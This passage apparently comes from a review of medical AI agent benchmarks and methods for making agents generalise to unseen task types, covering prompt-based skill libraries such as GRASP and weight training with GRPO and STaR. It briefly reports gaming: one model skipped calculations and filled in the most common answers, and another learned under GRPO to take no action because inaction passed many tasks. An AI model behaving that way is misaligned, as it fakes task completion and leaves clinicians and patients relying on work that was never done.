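Difficulty also varies between kinds of work when the tasks are longer and the benchmark executes the agent's orders. For PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues adapted 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice through the record system. An agent may have to review a patient's history, choose a treatment, place the orders and write a note. Each task has its own server, which applies the agent's changes to the records, and the agent can take up to 100 turns. Programs and a judging model check an average of six to seven points per task, and the agent must pass all of them to succeed.

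The table gives the results for five of the twelve models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Diagnosis and interpretation (13 tasks) | Prescribing (26) | Treatment planning (27) | Workup and risk assessment (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.6% | 28.2% | 21.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.9% | 24.4% | 12.3% | 25.5% |
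| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.8% | 27.5% |

Treatment planning has the lowest score for eight of the twelve models. Liu and colleagues attribute its difficulty to its open-ended, multistep nature. They describe it as consistently the hardest category, which is roughly right for the stronger models but overstates the pattern, because GPT-5.5 does about as badly at prescribing as at treatment planning, and Qwen3.6-Plus does better at treatment planning than at anything else.

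GPT-5.5's scores differ by at most 14 points across the categories here, but range from 0% to 100% across MedAgentBench task types. One reason is that the categories are much broader. Each covers many tasks with different steps, so easy and hard tasks average out. A MedAgentBench type repeats the same steps for 30 patients, so a single obstacle can make the model fail all 30 tasks.

The obstacles also differ. Averaged across the models, about half of the failed checks concern clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent left out a required detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. When the agent failed to act, it had usually written the correct order in its note but never placed it, as in the magnesium example.

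Newer agents' performance still varies widely between kinds of task. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks in nine categories, most of which involve medical images or data analysis rather than placing orders. Each agent had one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 57.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 50.7%.

| Category (tasks) | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
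|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations from records (6) | Every answer correct | 100% | 33% |
| Cancer survival prediction (5) | Better than two statistical models on three measures | 100% | 100% |
| Marking tumour areas on a slide (10) | Close match with the reference areas | 90% | 80% |
| Predicting new diagnoses (6) | At least as good as a reference model | 83% | 100% |
| Correcting X-ray reports (10) | No significant error left | 50% | 60% |
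| Picking out slides with tumour (10) | Exactly the right set | 50% | 30% |
| Finding planted errors in a database (8) | Every required error found | 50% | 38% |
| Abnormalities on chest CT (10) | Every label correct | 20% | 30% |
| Knee MRI questions (10) | All six answers correct | 20% | 20% |

One task is worth 10 to 20 points in these columns, so small differences mean little. Large differences depend partly on the pass mark. The calculation category has 51 questions, which are split among five tasks and then combined in a sixth. GPT-6 Astra answered 47 correctly in the separate tasks and 50 in the combined one, but it passed only two of the six tasks because one wrong answer fails a whole task. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes, so the 67-point difference between the two agents comes from five wrong answers.

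Difficulty also depends on how a benchmark groups questions into tasks. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, answered 48 of 51 questions correctly when they came in separate tasks but only 27 when they were combined into one. The questions, patients and correct answers were the same. In the combined task, the model skipped 24 calculations and instead filled in the most common answers from the examples it had received.

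The low scores on CT and MRI seem to reflect a more basic weakness in interpreting scans. In the runs that HealthAgentBench reviewed, agents loaded the scans and inspected selected slices, but their findings disagreed with the reference labels. The paper suggests that the agents may have trouble recognising subtle abnormalities and combining evidence across slices, although the way they received and stored the images may also have contributed.

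## What instructions learned from failures carry over to unseen task types

One sentence in an agent's prompt could correct a mistake such as searching for blood glucose under the wrong code. Several teams generate such instructions from agents' own mistakes. The agent attempts practice tasks, then a language model reviews the failures and writes instructions to include in the prompt for later tasks. The weights of the agent's model stay the same. The practice tasks all belong to familiar types, so the instructions can help on unseen types only if similar mistakes occur there.

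### A note after every failure

The simplest such method is the memory Chen and colleagues added to their agent for the second version of MedAgentBench. When the agent failed a task, a model received the task, the agent's response, the grader's output and the current prompt, and wrote a note of one to three sentences to correct the main mistake. Each note began with "when asked" and the request it applied to. From then on, the agent received every note with every task.

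Chen and colleagues collected notes from up to five failed tasks of each original type, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 91.0% to 98.0%. The agent had failed only 27 of the 300 tasks, so it needed few notes. The one note they print is for a task in which the agent must report the latest HbA1c result and order a new test if that result is over a year old. The task instructions don't cover patients with no result, so the note adds that the agent should return −1 for them and order the test anyway.

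The 98.0% accuracy is for familiar task types, and it may be slightly too high even for those. Chen and colleagues planned to test only on tasks that had not supplied a note, but they report 96.67% accuracy on the four types that need the most tool calls. That matches 116 correct out of 120, the total number of tasks in those types, so the test may have included tasks that had supplied notes.

The paper reports a single score for the 300 new tasks, 88.67%. It does not state whether the agent had its notes and gives no second score for comparison, so readers cannot calculate how much the notes improved performance on the new types. Notes from the old types would not have prevented some of the reported failures. In one new type, the agent had to discontinue a duplicate order for heparin, a blood thinner, but did not know that this requires sending another MedicationRequest for the same drug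 with the status "cancelled". None of the ten original types involves cancelling an order, so no failure on them could have produced a note about how to do it.

One observation hints that a note can help with tasks other than its own. In the potassium task, the agent used to order a follow-up blood test even when the patient's potassium was normal. It stopped after the team added the HbA1c note, although they had added no note on potassium. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned how users phrase conditions. That is possible, but the agent's prompt already contained a rule for instructions of the form "if X, do Y and also Z", and the team had built the agent around both tasks. They also do not report how many times they repeated the comparison, and agents often behave differently between identical runs.

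Moll and colleagues tried the same kind of memory in their own harness, where agents fail much more often. With gpt-oss-120b, the memory grew to 332 notes, or about 34,500 tokens. Accuracy on familiar types hardly changed, from 40.6% to 41.2%. On held-out types it rose from 8.7% to 16.7%, but with a standard deviation of 15.6 points over five repetitions. The memory made no difference with GPT-4.1, which had gained seven points in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Two other learning methods gave GPT-4.1 exactly the same scores, so the procedure may have reverted to an empty prompt because no set of notes did better on the validation tasks.

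Stored experience can also make an agent worse. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, tested three open models on MedAgentBench. The models solved 41.2% of the tasks on average, and adding A-Mem, a general-purpose memory for agents, lowered this to 30.4%. Yang and colleagues blame the drop on the raw records of past runs, which are full of details about other patients. Their method, which removes names, addresses and values from each lesson before storing it, raised the average to 60.9%. They held out no task types, so the result does not show how much of the gain would carry over to unseen task types.

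### How GRASP decides what to keep

Moll and colleagues' GRASP tests every proposed skill before the agent may keep it. Each skill describes when it applies, what to do, sometimes how to check the result, and an example of a wrong and a corrected attempt. The collection of skills, called the library, starts empty and can hold at most ten. After each batch of 48 practice tasks, the method goes through four steps:

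1. A model reads each failed attempt beside the expected answer and labels the mistake. The label has to point to a remedy, so "date filter omitted" is acceptable and "wrong answer" is not.
2. The model groups the failures by label and, starting with the largest group, drafts up to four edits to the library. Each edit adds, changes or removes one skill.
3. The agent attempts a set of 36 earlier practice tasks, called the probe. Half are tasks that it failed before and half are tasks that it solved. It does this once with the current library and once with each edited version.
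4. The method applies the best edit that passes the acceptance rule, or none.

The rule compares four counts. With the current library, the agent now solves F₀ of the tasks it failed before and fails R₀ of the tasks it solved before. With the edited library, the same counts are F and R. The edit passes only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

The first inequality holds only if the edit fixes more tasks than it breaks. The second holds only if the number of broken tasks does not increase, however many others the edit fixes. Rerunning the current library matters because an agent's results vary between runs and the library may have changed since the first attempt.

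The following invented example has 18 tasks in each half of the probe.

| Library | Past failures now solved (F) | Past successes now failed (R) | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current library | 3 | 2 | – | Baseline |
| Add "After reading a level, always place an order" | 13 | 5 | (13 − 3) − (5 − 2) = 7 | Reject, because 5 > 2 |
| Add "If the level is below the threshold, place the order before finishing" | 8 | 2 | (8 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 5 | Accept |
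| Remove an old skill about dates | 2 | 1 | (2 − 3) − (1 − 2) = 0 | Reject, because nothing is gained |

The instruction to always place an order has the highest net gain because it stops the agent from forgetting orders. But it also makes the agent order drugs for three more patients who don't need them, so the second inequality rules it out. With the accepted version, two attempts that previously succeeded still fail. The model therefore receives those two attempts and may draft a narrower wording, which replaces the original only if it scores higher on the same probe.

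The rule is based only on the number of broken tasks, so an edit can still break one task if it repairs another. The probe, like the validation tasks, contains only familiar types, so an instruction can pass whether it would help or mislead the agent on an unseen type.

With gpt-oss-120b on version 1, the method accepted 16% of proposed edits and changed the library after 64% of batches. The final library contained five skills on average, totaling about 5,600 tokens. Testing with the probe uses 411 of the 534 model calls per batch.

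### Gains on familiar and held-out types

The tables show accuracy in percent without skills and with GRASP's skills, followed by the standard deviation of the score with skills. The number of repetitions is in brackets after each model. In version 1, every model improved on both groups of task types.

| Version 1 | Familiar types | Familiar gain | Held-out types | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
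| gpt-oss-120b (5) | 40.6 → 88.8 ± 5.8 | 48.2 | 8.7 → 56.3 ± 14.5 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (5) | 47.7 → 70.0 ± 5.5 | 22.3 | 3.1 → 52.3 ± 14.7 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (3) | 54.2 → 71.4 ± 1.8 | 17.2 | 18.1 → 41.7 ± 20.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (3) | 45.5 → 84.9 ± 0.9 | 39.4 | 0.3 → 27.2 ± 16.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort (3) | 45.1 → 85.4 ± 10.4 | 40.3 | 1.7 → 80.6 ± 6.7 | 78.9 |

For gpt-oss-120b, the two gains are almost equal, so its raw gap barely changed (31.9 points before learning, 32.5 after). For DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.4, the transferred gain is larger.

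The held-out scores started near zero and had more room to improve, so the share of the possible gain that each model achieved is a fairer measure. GPT-5.4 achieved 73% of the possible gain on familiar types and 80% on held-out types. gpt-oss-120b achieved 81% and 52%, and GPT-4.1 achieved 72% and 27%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 therefore learned about equally well from practice on familiar types, and most of the difference between them appeared on held-out types.

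In version 2 the gains are much smaller.

| Version 2 | Familiar types | Familiar gain | Held-out types | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (5) | 61.1 → 76.9 ± 4.0 | 15.8 | 75.2 → 86.0 ± 1.5 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (5) | 20.4 → 30.9 ± 14.7 | 10.5 | 83.6 → 67.0 ± 22.5 | −16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (3) | 44.6 → 67.2 ± 2.7 | 22.6 | 76.3 → 80.0 ± 3.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (3) | 70.5 → 70.3 ± 1.6 | −0.2 | 84.9 → 82.8 ± 1.0 | −2.1 |
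| GPT-5.4, low effort (3) | 59.9 → 63.3 ± 3.3 | 3.4 | 82.7 → 80.0 ± 4.7 | −2.7 |

DeepSeek improved on familiar task types but lost 16.6 points on held-out ones. Skills that make an agent more likely to act would have this effect if most patients in the held-out types need no order, as the numbering of the types suggests, but scores varied too much between repetitions to be sure. SkillX, another method that Moll and colleagues tested, lowered DeepSeek's held-out score much more, from 83.6% to 28.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.0. Instructions learned on some task types can therefore greatly reduce performance on others.

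With gpt-oss-120b, GRASP and three other methods all scored between 86.0% and 87.1% on these types, or about 52 of the 60 tasks, although they store very different things. Their similar scores are further evidence that nearly all the points on these types come from placing no orders. Moll and colleagues do not claim that GRASP is better than the other methods here.

On familiar task types, no method stopped GPT-5.4 from running out of actions during long searches. With GRASP's skills, it reached the action limit slightly more often, in 8.7 of 64 test tasks per run, up from 6.7 without them.

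### The same check on five other methods

GRASP's results on version 1 could come from the acceptance check, the skills themselves, or both. To separate these effects, Moll and colleagues added the same check to five other methods and tested them with gpt-oss-120b on version 1, with five repetitions each. The table shows average accuracy in percent without and with the check, with each method proposing one change at a time.

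| Method | What it adds to the prompt | Familiar types | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | A note after each failure, as in Chen and colleagues' agent | 41.2 → 45.6 | 16.7 → 17.3 |
| Batch memory | The same notes, added once per batch | 34.4 → 49.4 | 13.0 → 13.7 |
| ExpeL | Up to 20 rules from comparing failed and successful runs | 49.1 → 52.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| SkillX | Skills from successful runs that share words with the task | 53.1 → 57.5 | 21.3 → 20.0 |
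| Evo-MedAgent | The most relevant past cases and rules | 67.8 → 69.4 | 31.3 → 30.7 |
| GRASP | A small library of skills | 40.1 → 73.4 | 27.2 → 50.9 |

All five competing methods improved on familiar task types, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. On held-out types, none changed by more than 1.3 points, far less than the variation between repetitions. For these methods, the check selected instructions that helped only on familiar types.

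Moll and colleagues also let each method compare up to four proposals at a time, as GRASP normally does. Batch memory then reached 62.2% on familiar types and 22.0% on held-out ones, the only clear held-out improvement among the other methods. Evo-MedAgent fell to 55.7% and 26.1%, below its scores without any check. GRASP reached 88.8% and 56.3%. Extra computing does not explain its lead, since Batch memory used slightly more model calls than GRASP on the probe, and Evo-MedAgent used about fifty times as many.

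Moll and colleagues conclude from this that instructions generalise when the check works on a small library whose entries the writer can also change and remove. The results only partly fit that account. ExpeL's list is also limited, and its writer can edit and delete rules, yet the check left its held-out score at 12.0%. One visible difference is that ExpeL's entries contain less. Its 20 rules take up about 1,200 tokens, or 60 each, while a GRASP skill averages more than 1,000 and includes a worked example. Detail can't be the whole explanation either, because SkillX puts more than 50,000 tokens into the prompt and gains much less.

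When GRASP accepted every edit without the check, one per batch, accuracy on familiar types was no better than with no skills (40.1% against 40.6%). On held-out types it still averaged 27.2% against 8.7%, though with a standard deviation of 24.7 points. When the writer drafted four edits per batch and the method applied them all, accuracy on familiar types reached 63.5%. So unchecked skills have some value, even if the check adds a great deal. Moll and colleagues also ran GRASP with a writer that could only add skills, which lowered accuracy on familiar types by 8.6 points. They do not report held-out scores for that version, which would have tested their explanation most directly.

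### Skills written by another model

A model can do badly on an unseen type because its skills are poor or because it fails to follow good ones. To find out which matters more, Moll and colleagues had three models exchange their finished skill libraries on version 1. Each cell shows accuracy on familiar types, then on held-out types. Scores are averaged over three repetitions, except where a model's own score comes from the main experiment.

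| Author of the skills | gpt-oss-120b does the tasks | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite does the tasks | GPT-5.4 does the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6 / 8.7 | 54.2 / 18.1 | 45.1 / 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8 / 56.3 | 79.7 / 36.1 | 72.4 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6 / 57.8 | 71.4 / 41.7 | 69.3 / 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 / 77.8 | 76.6 / 71.1 | 85.4 / 80.6 |

All three models scored between 71% and 81% on the held-out types with skills written by GPT-5.4, but only 36% to 56% with skills written by gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4 scored 29 points lower with gpt-oss-120b's skills than with its own. The scores with Gemini's skills vary too much between repetitions to interpret. For the other two sets of skills, at least, the held-out score depended more on which model wrote the skills than on which model used them.

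This is a likely reason why GPT-4.1 fell so far behind GPT-5.4 on unseen types. GPT-4.1 may have written skills that fixed the familiar tasks but were worded too narrowly to help with others. The exchange did not include GPT-4.1, so this explanation is untested. If GPT-4.1 scored near 75% with GPT-5.4's library, that would show that it can follow such skills but had failed to write them.

Skills borrowed from another model can lower an agent's scores on familiar task types. With GPT-5.4's library instead of its own, gpt-oss-120b scored 21.5 points higher on held-out types but 12.8 points lower on familiar ones, because its own library had been selected to fix its mistakes on the familiar types. A hospital that used gpt-oss-120b would do better overall with the borrowed library only if more than about 37% of its tasks belonged to unseen types. GPT-5.4's skills improved Gemini's scores on both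 familiar and held-out types.

Outside medicine, models also do better on familiar tasks with their own skills than with borrowed ones. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports 18 skill exchanges between three models, all tested on the benchmarks on which the skills were learned. In every exchange, borrowed skills beat no skills, by 2.85 to 50 points, but did worse than the model's own. If the held-out result from GRASP is typical, a team that tests borrowed skills only on familiar tasks will underestimate them.

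Instructions written by a strong model do not always help weaker models, however. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave four weaker models skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under three methods. Skills from two of the methods transferred, but those from the third, AutoSkill, made the weaker models perform worse than they did with no skills. Similarly, Moll and colleagues found that no weaker model scored above 35.0% on held-out types when given the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote for the five rival methods. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5.4 itself had scored at most 16.7% with the same methods, so its instructions had little benefit to pass on.

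### Why the skills carry over

Moll and colleagues think the skills transfer because they record how a particular environment works, such as the format of a date or of the final answer, and these facts hold for every task type in that environment. The critical review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns against treating every improvement from stored text as the transfer of a skill, so other possible causes of a higher held-out score should also be considered.

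Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Batch memory places its notes in the same part of the prompt as GRASP but makes the agent worse on familiar types, and skills learned on a non-clinical database left gpt-oss-120b at 1.1% on the held-out types. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) suggests the same for office and programming tasks. It split a skill library in half by how useful each skill looked for the tasks, then gave the agent the same number of skills from one half or the other. The agent solved more tasks with skills from the half that looked more useful.

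General good habits could also carry over without knowledge of the environment. In *EvoSkill* (2026), a skill about persisting with a search, learned on one set of questions, raised accuracy on a different benchmark by 5.3 points. That is much less than the 47.6 points that gpt-oss-120b gained, so such habits probably account for only a small part of GRASP's result.

The printed examples of GRASP's skills mostly support the explanation. Two skills require a time zone in every date and a database query before every answer. A skill about naloxone lists drug codes that, according to Moll and colleagues, belong to the benchmark's test server and should not be mistaken for standard ones. None of this is medical knowledge, but the team hand-picked the four skills it prints in full and does not present them as typical.

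One of the four shows that a skill can pass Moll and colleagues' check even if part of it is wrong, because the check measures whether the agent succeeds. In this skill, GPT-5.4 wrote that an agent must never use a patient's record number directly in a request and must first look up the server's own identifier for that patient. Yet in an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent puts the record number straight into its request and receives the right laboratory result. The extra lookup seems unnecessary on this server, and it uses up one of only eight actions. The skill may still help because it also forbids the agent to send several requests before the first reply arrives. A hospital that reviews its agent's skills should therefore not assume that every statement in them is correct.

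Practice with an interface can help a model on task types that the practice did not include. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on MedAgentBench tasks in which the prompt spelled out every request to send, so the model only had to carry them out in an unfamiliar harness. This practice covered four of the ten task types. When the team combined it with ordinary training in other harnesses, accuracy improved about as much on the other six types as on those four. The ordinary training included all ten types, so the result concerns the interface and not the steps of an unseen task.

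The most serious alternative explanation is that the held-out types in version 1 are hardly new. They are probably the two blood glucose queries, and one of the familiar types asks for the latest magnesium level within 24 hours. In all three, the agent searches for laboratory results, checks their dates and returns only a number. A skill that stops the agent from answering the magnesium query in a full sentence would also help with the glucose queries. In their public code, Moll and colleagues demonstrate GRASP on the magnesium task alone, which suggests that the task is well suited to learning such skills.

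This alternative is compatible with their explanation, because the required form of an answer is also a fact about the environment. But it narrows what the experiment can establish. Similarity between the tasks also leaves some results unexplained. The rival methods practised on the same magnesium tasks but scored no higher than 31% with gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1 reached only 27.2% after practising on them. A lesson from the magnesium tasks apparently helps with the glucose tasks only if the writer states it generally enough.

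The glucose queries need no order, and most of the held-out patients in version 2 probably need none either, so the experiments do not show whether skills learned on some protocols help an agent place the right order under another. Moll and colleagues have released their code and the learned libraries, so another team could test this by repeating the comparison with the potassium and HbA1c types held out and enough patients who need an order.

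## What training the model's weights carries over to unseen task types

Skills and notes in the prompt don't change the model, so a hospital can restore its original agent by deleting them. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute each next word. Training therefore affects every task the model attempts, including types it was not trained on, and can improve or worsen its performance on them. Most experiments that train the weights use small open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

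### Learning from demonstrations and from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are transcripts of tasks done correctly. A demonstration of the magnesium order contains the instruction, the GET request, the server's list of results, the POST request with the right dose and the final answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write what the agent wrote at each point in the transcript. The server's replies are part of the model's input, but the model is not trained to produce them. In a variant called STaR, the model attempts the practice tasks, and its successful attempts become the demonstrations used to fine-tune it.

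Reinforcement learning needs a grader but no demonstrations. The usual method for these agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it wrote in the better attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the worse ones. The strength of this push depends on the attempt's advantage, which Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, define as

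Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts at the task, and std is the standard deviation. With four attempts and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are:

| Outcome of the four attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One succeeds | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Three succeed | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
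| None succeeds | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All succeed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A success changes the weights more when it is rare in its group than when it is common. If all four attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. This holds even if one attempt came much closer than the others, because the formula uses only the rewards. The model therefore learns nothing from practising a task it always fails.

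The advantage also applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt. If the agent finds the right magnesium level and then orders the wrong dose, training discourages the correct lookup along with the wrong order. Over many attempts this evens out, because successful attempts also include the same lookup.

### Training on every type: MedAgentBench-v3

Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and, separately, with fine-tuning on the 401 training tasks of their corrected benchmark. They gave it four attempts at each of the 107 test tasks, which are of the same types as the training tasks. The untrained model succeeded in 16.6% of attempts, compared with 18.2% after GRPO and 34.1% after fine-tuning.

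GRPO barely improved performance. Most of the gain came from one task type, average blood glucose, where successes rose from 2 to 7 out of 24 attempts. Ten of the 19 task types in the test set scored zero both before and after GRPO. Mantravadi and colleagues explain that the model never solved these tasks, so it received no signal from them (third row of the table above).

Their measurements only partly fit that explanation. They gave partial credit for an order of the right kind and deducted points for finishing without using a tool, so failed attempts could still earn different rewards. The ten types make up just over half of the tasks. If none of them had produced a signal, rewards should have been equal within at least half of the training groups, but on average this happened in only about a fifth. The model must have received some signal on many of these tasks. It may have learned to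 send the right kind of order without learning to fill in the details correctly.

The comparison also favours fine-tuning because it went through its examples three times, while GRPO went through the tasks once, in 89 steps. Knorr and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on FHIR-AgentBench, a set of clinicians' questions about real hospital records. They used 3,000 steps and eight attempts per question instead of four, and accuracy rose from 19.7% to 76.7%. Before training, the model could answer 47% of these questions at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 21% of MedAgentBench-v3 tasks at least once in four. Leaving out groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed raised the final accuracy from 62% to 77%. So reinforcement learning can teach a small model a great deal about an unfamiliar record system if the model sometimes succeeds from the start. However,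 the questions don't require the model to place orders, and the test included no question types that were left out of training.

GRPO can also teach a model to do nothing. On the uncorrected benchmark, where an agent that takes no action passes 41.7% of the tasks, Qwen3-8B learned this within 200 steps and then failed every task that needed action. This habit would probably carry over to unseen protocols.

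### Codes that the model cannot discover

Naloxone orders, which need one exact code, show most clearly what demonstrations can add. During GRPO, the model sent the right kind of order with plausible but wrong codes, such as one for giving a medication. Every wrong code earned the same reward, so the model could not learn from its wrong guesses which codes were closer. Demonstrations contain the correct code, and the model fine-tuned on them reproduced it for new patients.

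Mantravadi and colleagues argue that GRPO erased some of the model's existing knowledge, citing a drop in its naloxone score from 20.8% to 16.7%. The drop is from five successes to four in 24 attempts. A third of the naloxone patients in the benchmark need no order, so some of those successes may not have involved a code.

Fine-tuning here makes the model memorise a fact about one task type. If the hospital introduces a protocol for another drug, the model needs a new code, which it can neither guess nor work out from the code for naloxone. The hospital has to write the new code into the task or give the agent a way to look it up. Training an agent to look codes up would make sense, because that habit could apply to any drug, but the demonstrations in this experiment taught the codes directly.

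New demonstrations also take work to produce. Mantravadi and colleagues first asked GPT-5.5 to produce them, but it solved only about 16% of the training tasks using their tools. They then wrote a program that applied the known rule for each task type to each patient's data, and the grader accepted its results on 354 of the 401 tasks. This method requires someone to code a rule for every task type, which nobody has done for an unseen type.

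### Trained models on types kept out of training

In the previous experiment, every task type appeared in training. Wang and colleagues trained three small models on 26 task types, as comparisons for their own method, and tested them on those types and six held-out ones. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved on familiar types, then on held-out types. The GRASP column gives the results of adding skills to the prompt, on the same split, without changing the weights.

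| Model | Untrained | GRASP's skills | STaR | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.8 / 20.0 | 54.6 / 31.7 | 61.2 / 30.0 | 68.5 / 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.8 / 31.7 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 55.8 / 36.7 | 72.3 / 26.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.8 / 6.7 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 56.2 / 33.3 | 55.4 / 38.3 |

After training with GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B gained 27.7 percentage points on familiar task types and 18.3 on held-out ones. Of the 60 held-out tasks, it solved 12 that it had failed before training and failed one that it had solved, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its score on fifteen further types also rose, from 38.4% to 51.6%.

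The smaller Qwen model (4B) gained almost as much on familiar types (26.5 points) but lost 5.0 points on held-out ones. That loss is three tasks out of 60, too few to show that training did harm, but there is no sign that training on 26 task types helped the model with the other six. After training, the 4B model was slightly better than the 9B model on familiar types and clearly worse on unseen ones.

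Gemma-4-E4B probably gained so much simply because training taught it some basic knowledge of how to work in this harness. Before training, it failed nearly all tasks, familiar or not, yet it solved 43.8% of the familiar ones with GRASP's skills in its prompt. It therefore seems to have had much of the ability already. Knowledge of the harness would help equally on all task types, as the facts about the environment in GRASP's skills do.

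STaR gained less than GRPO on familiar types with both Qwen models. For all three models, its gain on held-out types was about half its gain on familiar types (10.0 versus 20.4 points, 5.0 versus 10.0, and 26.6 versus 50.4). With so few held-out tasks, the similar ratios may be a coincidence, but STaR never lowered a held-out score. For the 4B model, STaR would have been the better choice for unseen types, even though GRPO gained more on familiar ones.

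The two trained Qwen models also had much left to learn. When Wang and colleagues trained the 9B model with reinforcement learning alone, it failed all eight attempts at 42% of the training tasks in the first round and at 19% in the last. On tasks it had failed before, it repeated the same mistake 68% of the time.

### Right procedure, wrong answer

Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' failed attempts by the first step that failed: finding the records, placing the orders or reporting the answer. The GRPO-trained 9B model reported a wrong final answer in 5.4% of its attempts on familiar task types and in 25.0% on unseen ones, more than any other method they tested. Both figures were measured after training, so they do not show that training caused the errors.

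An attempt counts in this group only if every step before the answer was correct, so in a quarter of the unseen tasks the agent found what it needed, handled the orders correctly, and still returned the wrong value. This is probably because each task type has its own convention for what to return. One requires the laboratory value, another requires −1 if there is no recent result, and a third requires a list. Training on 26 types teaches the model 26 conventions, and a new type may follow none of them. The figure is also high partly because the model does the earlier steps well, since a model that failed at the lookup would not be counted in this group.

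These errors are awkward for a hospital, because the record of such a run looks correct until someone checks the number at the end.

### The same pattern in database queries

Results on Wang and colleagues' SQL benchmark were similar. GRPO raised Qwen3.5-9B from 28.1% to 66.2% on familiar types and from 13.3% to 36.7% on held-out ones. STaR again achieved less, reaching 34.2% on familiar types and 21.7% on held-out ones. The held-out queries had to differ in form from the training queries, so near-copies are a less likely explanation for the held-out gain than they were on MedAgentBench.

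Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026), in *FHIRPath-QA*, separated more finely what can be new in a query. They fine-tuned three small OpenAI models to turn a question about a patient into a query in FHIRPath, a language for picking values out of FHIR records. The model writes one query and does not see the result, so it is not an agent in the full sense. The training questions come from 61 templates, minus nine that the team kept back for two of its three tests:

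| Test | What is new | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasings | The wording of a familiar question | Large gain for all three models |
| Queries | Four templates, about familiar kinds of resource | Gain for all three models |
| Resource types | Five templates that need kinds of resource absent from training | Loss of accuracy |

GPT-4o mini's accuracy on new phrasings rose from 27% to 79%. The same paper's detailed results are lower, at 73% for questions in clinicians' language and 66% for those in patients' language, so they cannot average 79%. Accuracy more than doubled by either set of figures. The paper shows the scores for the other two tests only in a chart.

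The loss on new resource types matters most here, because the untrained model did better on them. Two of the printed errors may show how this happens. In one, a patient asks how often they "took" potassium chloride. The correct query counts doses given in hospital, a resource type missing from the training set. The fine-tuned model counts prescriptions, which were in its training set, and returns zero instead of one. The other error involves finding the last ward in which a patient stayed. The model searches for the dates of the stay in the resource that describes the ward, but FHIR stores them in the resource for the hospital visit. Frew and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the models very good at the resources they were trained on but weakened their earlier ability to handle the rest of FHIR.

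### Outside medicine: new environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in the other four, where nothing about the interface stayed the same. The environments are a shopping site, a search engine for trivia questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

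Training carried over well within the same environment. After the 7B model was trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The average gain in other environments was just over three points, though gains were larger where the environments had something in common. Training with the search engine raised the 7B model's shopping score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box.

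The largest loss also occurred on the shopping site, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in the grid world. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the model came to depend on this list. That can't fully explain the drop, because the 3B model had the same training with the same lists, and its score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Like the two Qwen models on MedAgentBench, these two differ mainly in size, but here the smaller one benefited. Size alone evidently does not predict whether a model will gain or lose on unseen tasks.

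The kinds of errors changed as well as the number. On the shopping site, agents trained there lost track of what they had already done or seen in 4.3% of their errors, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

### Simulated consultations

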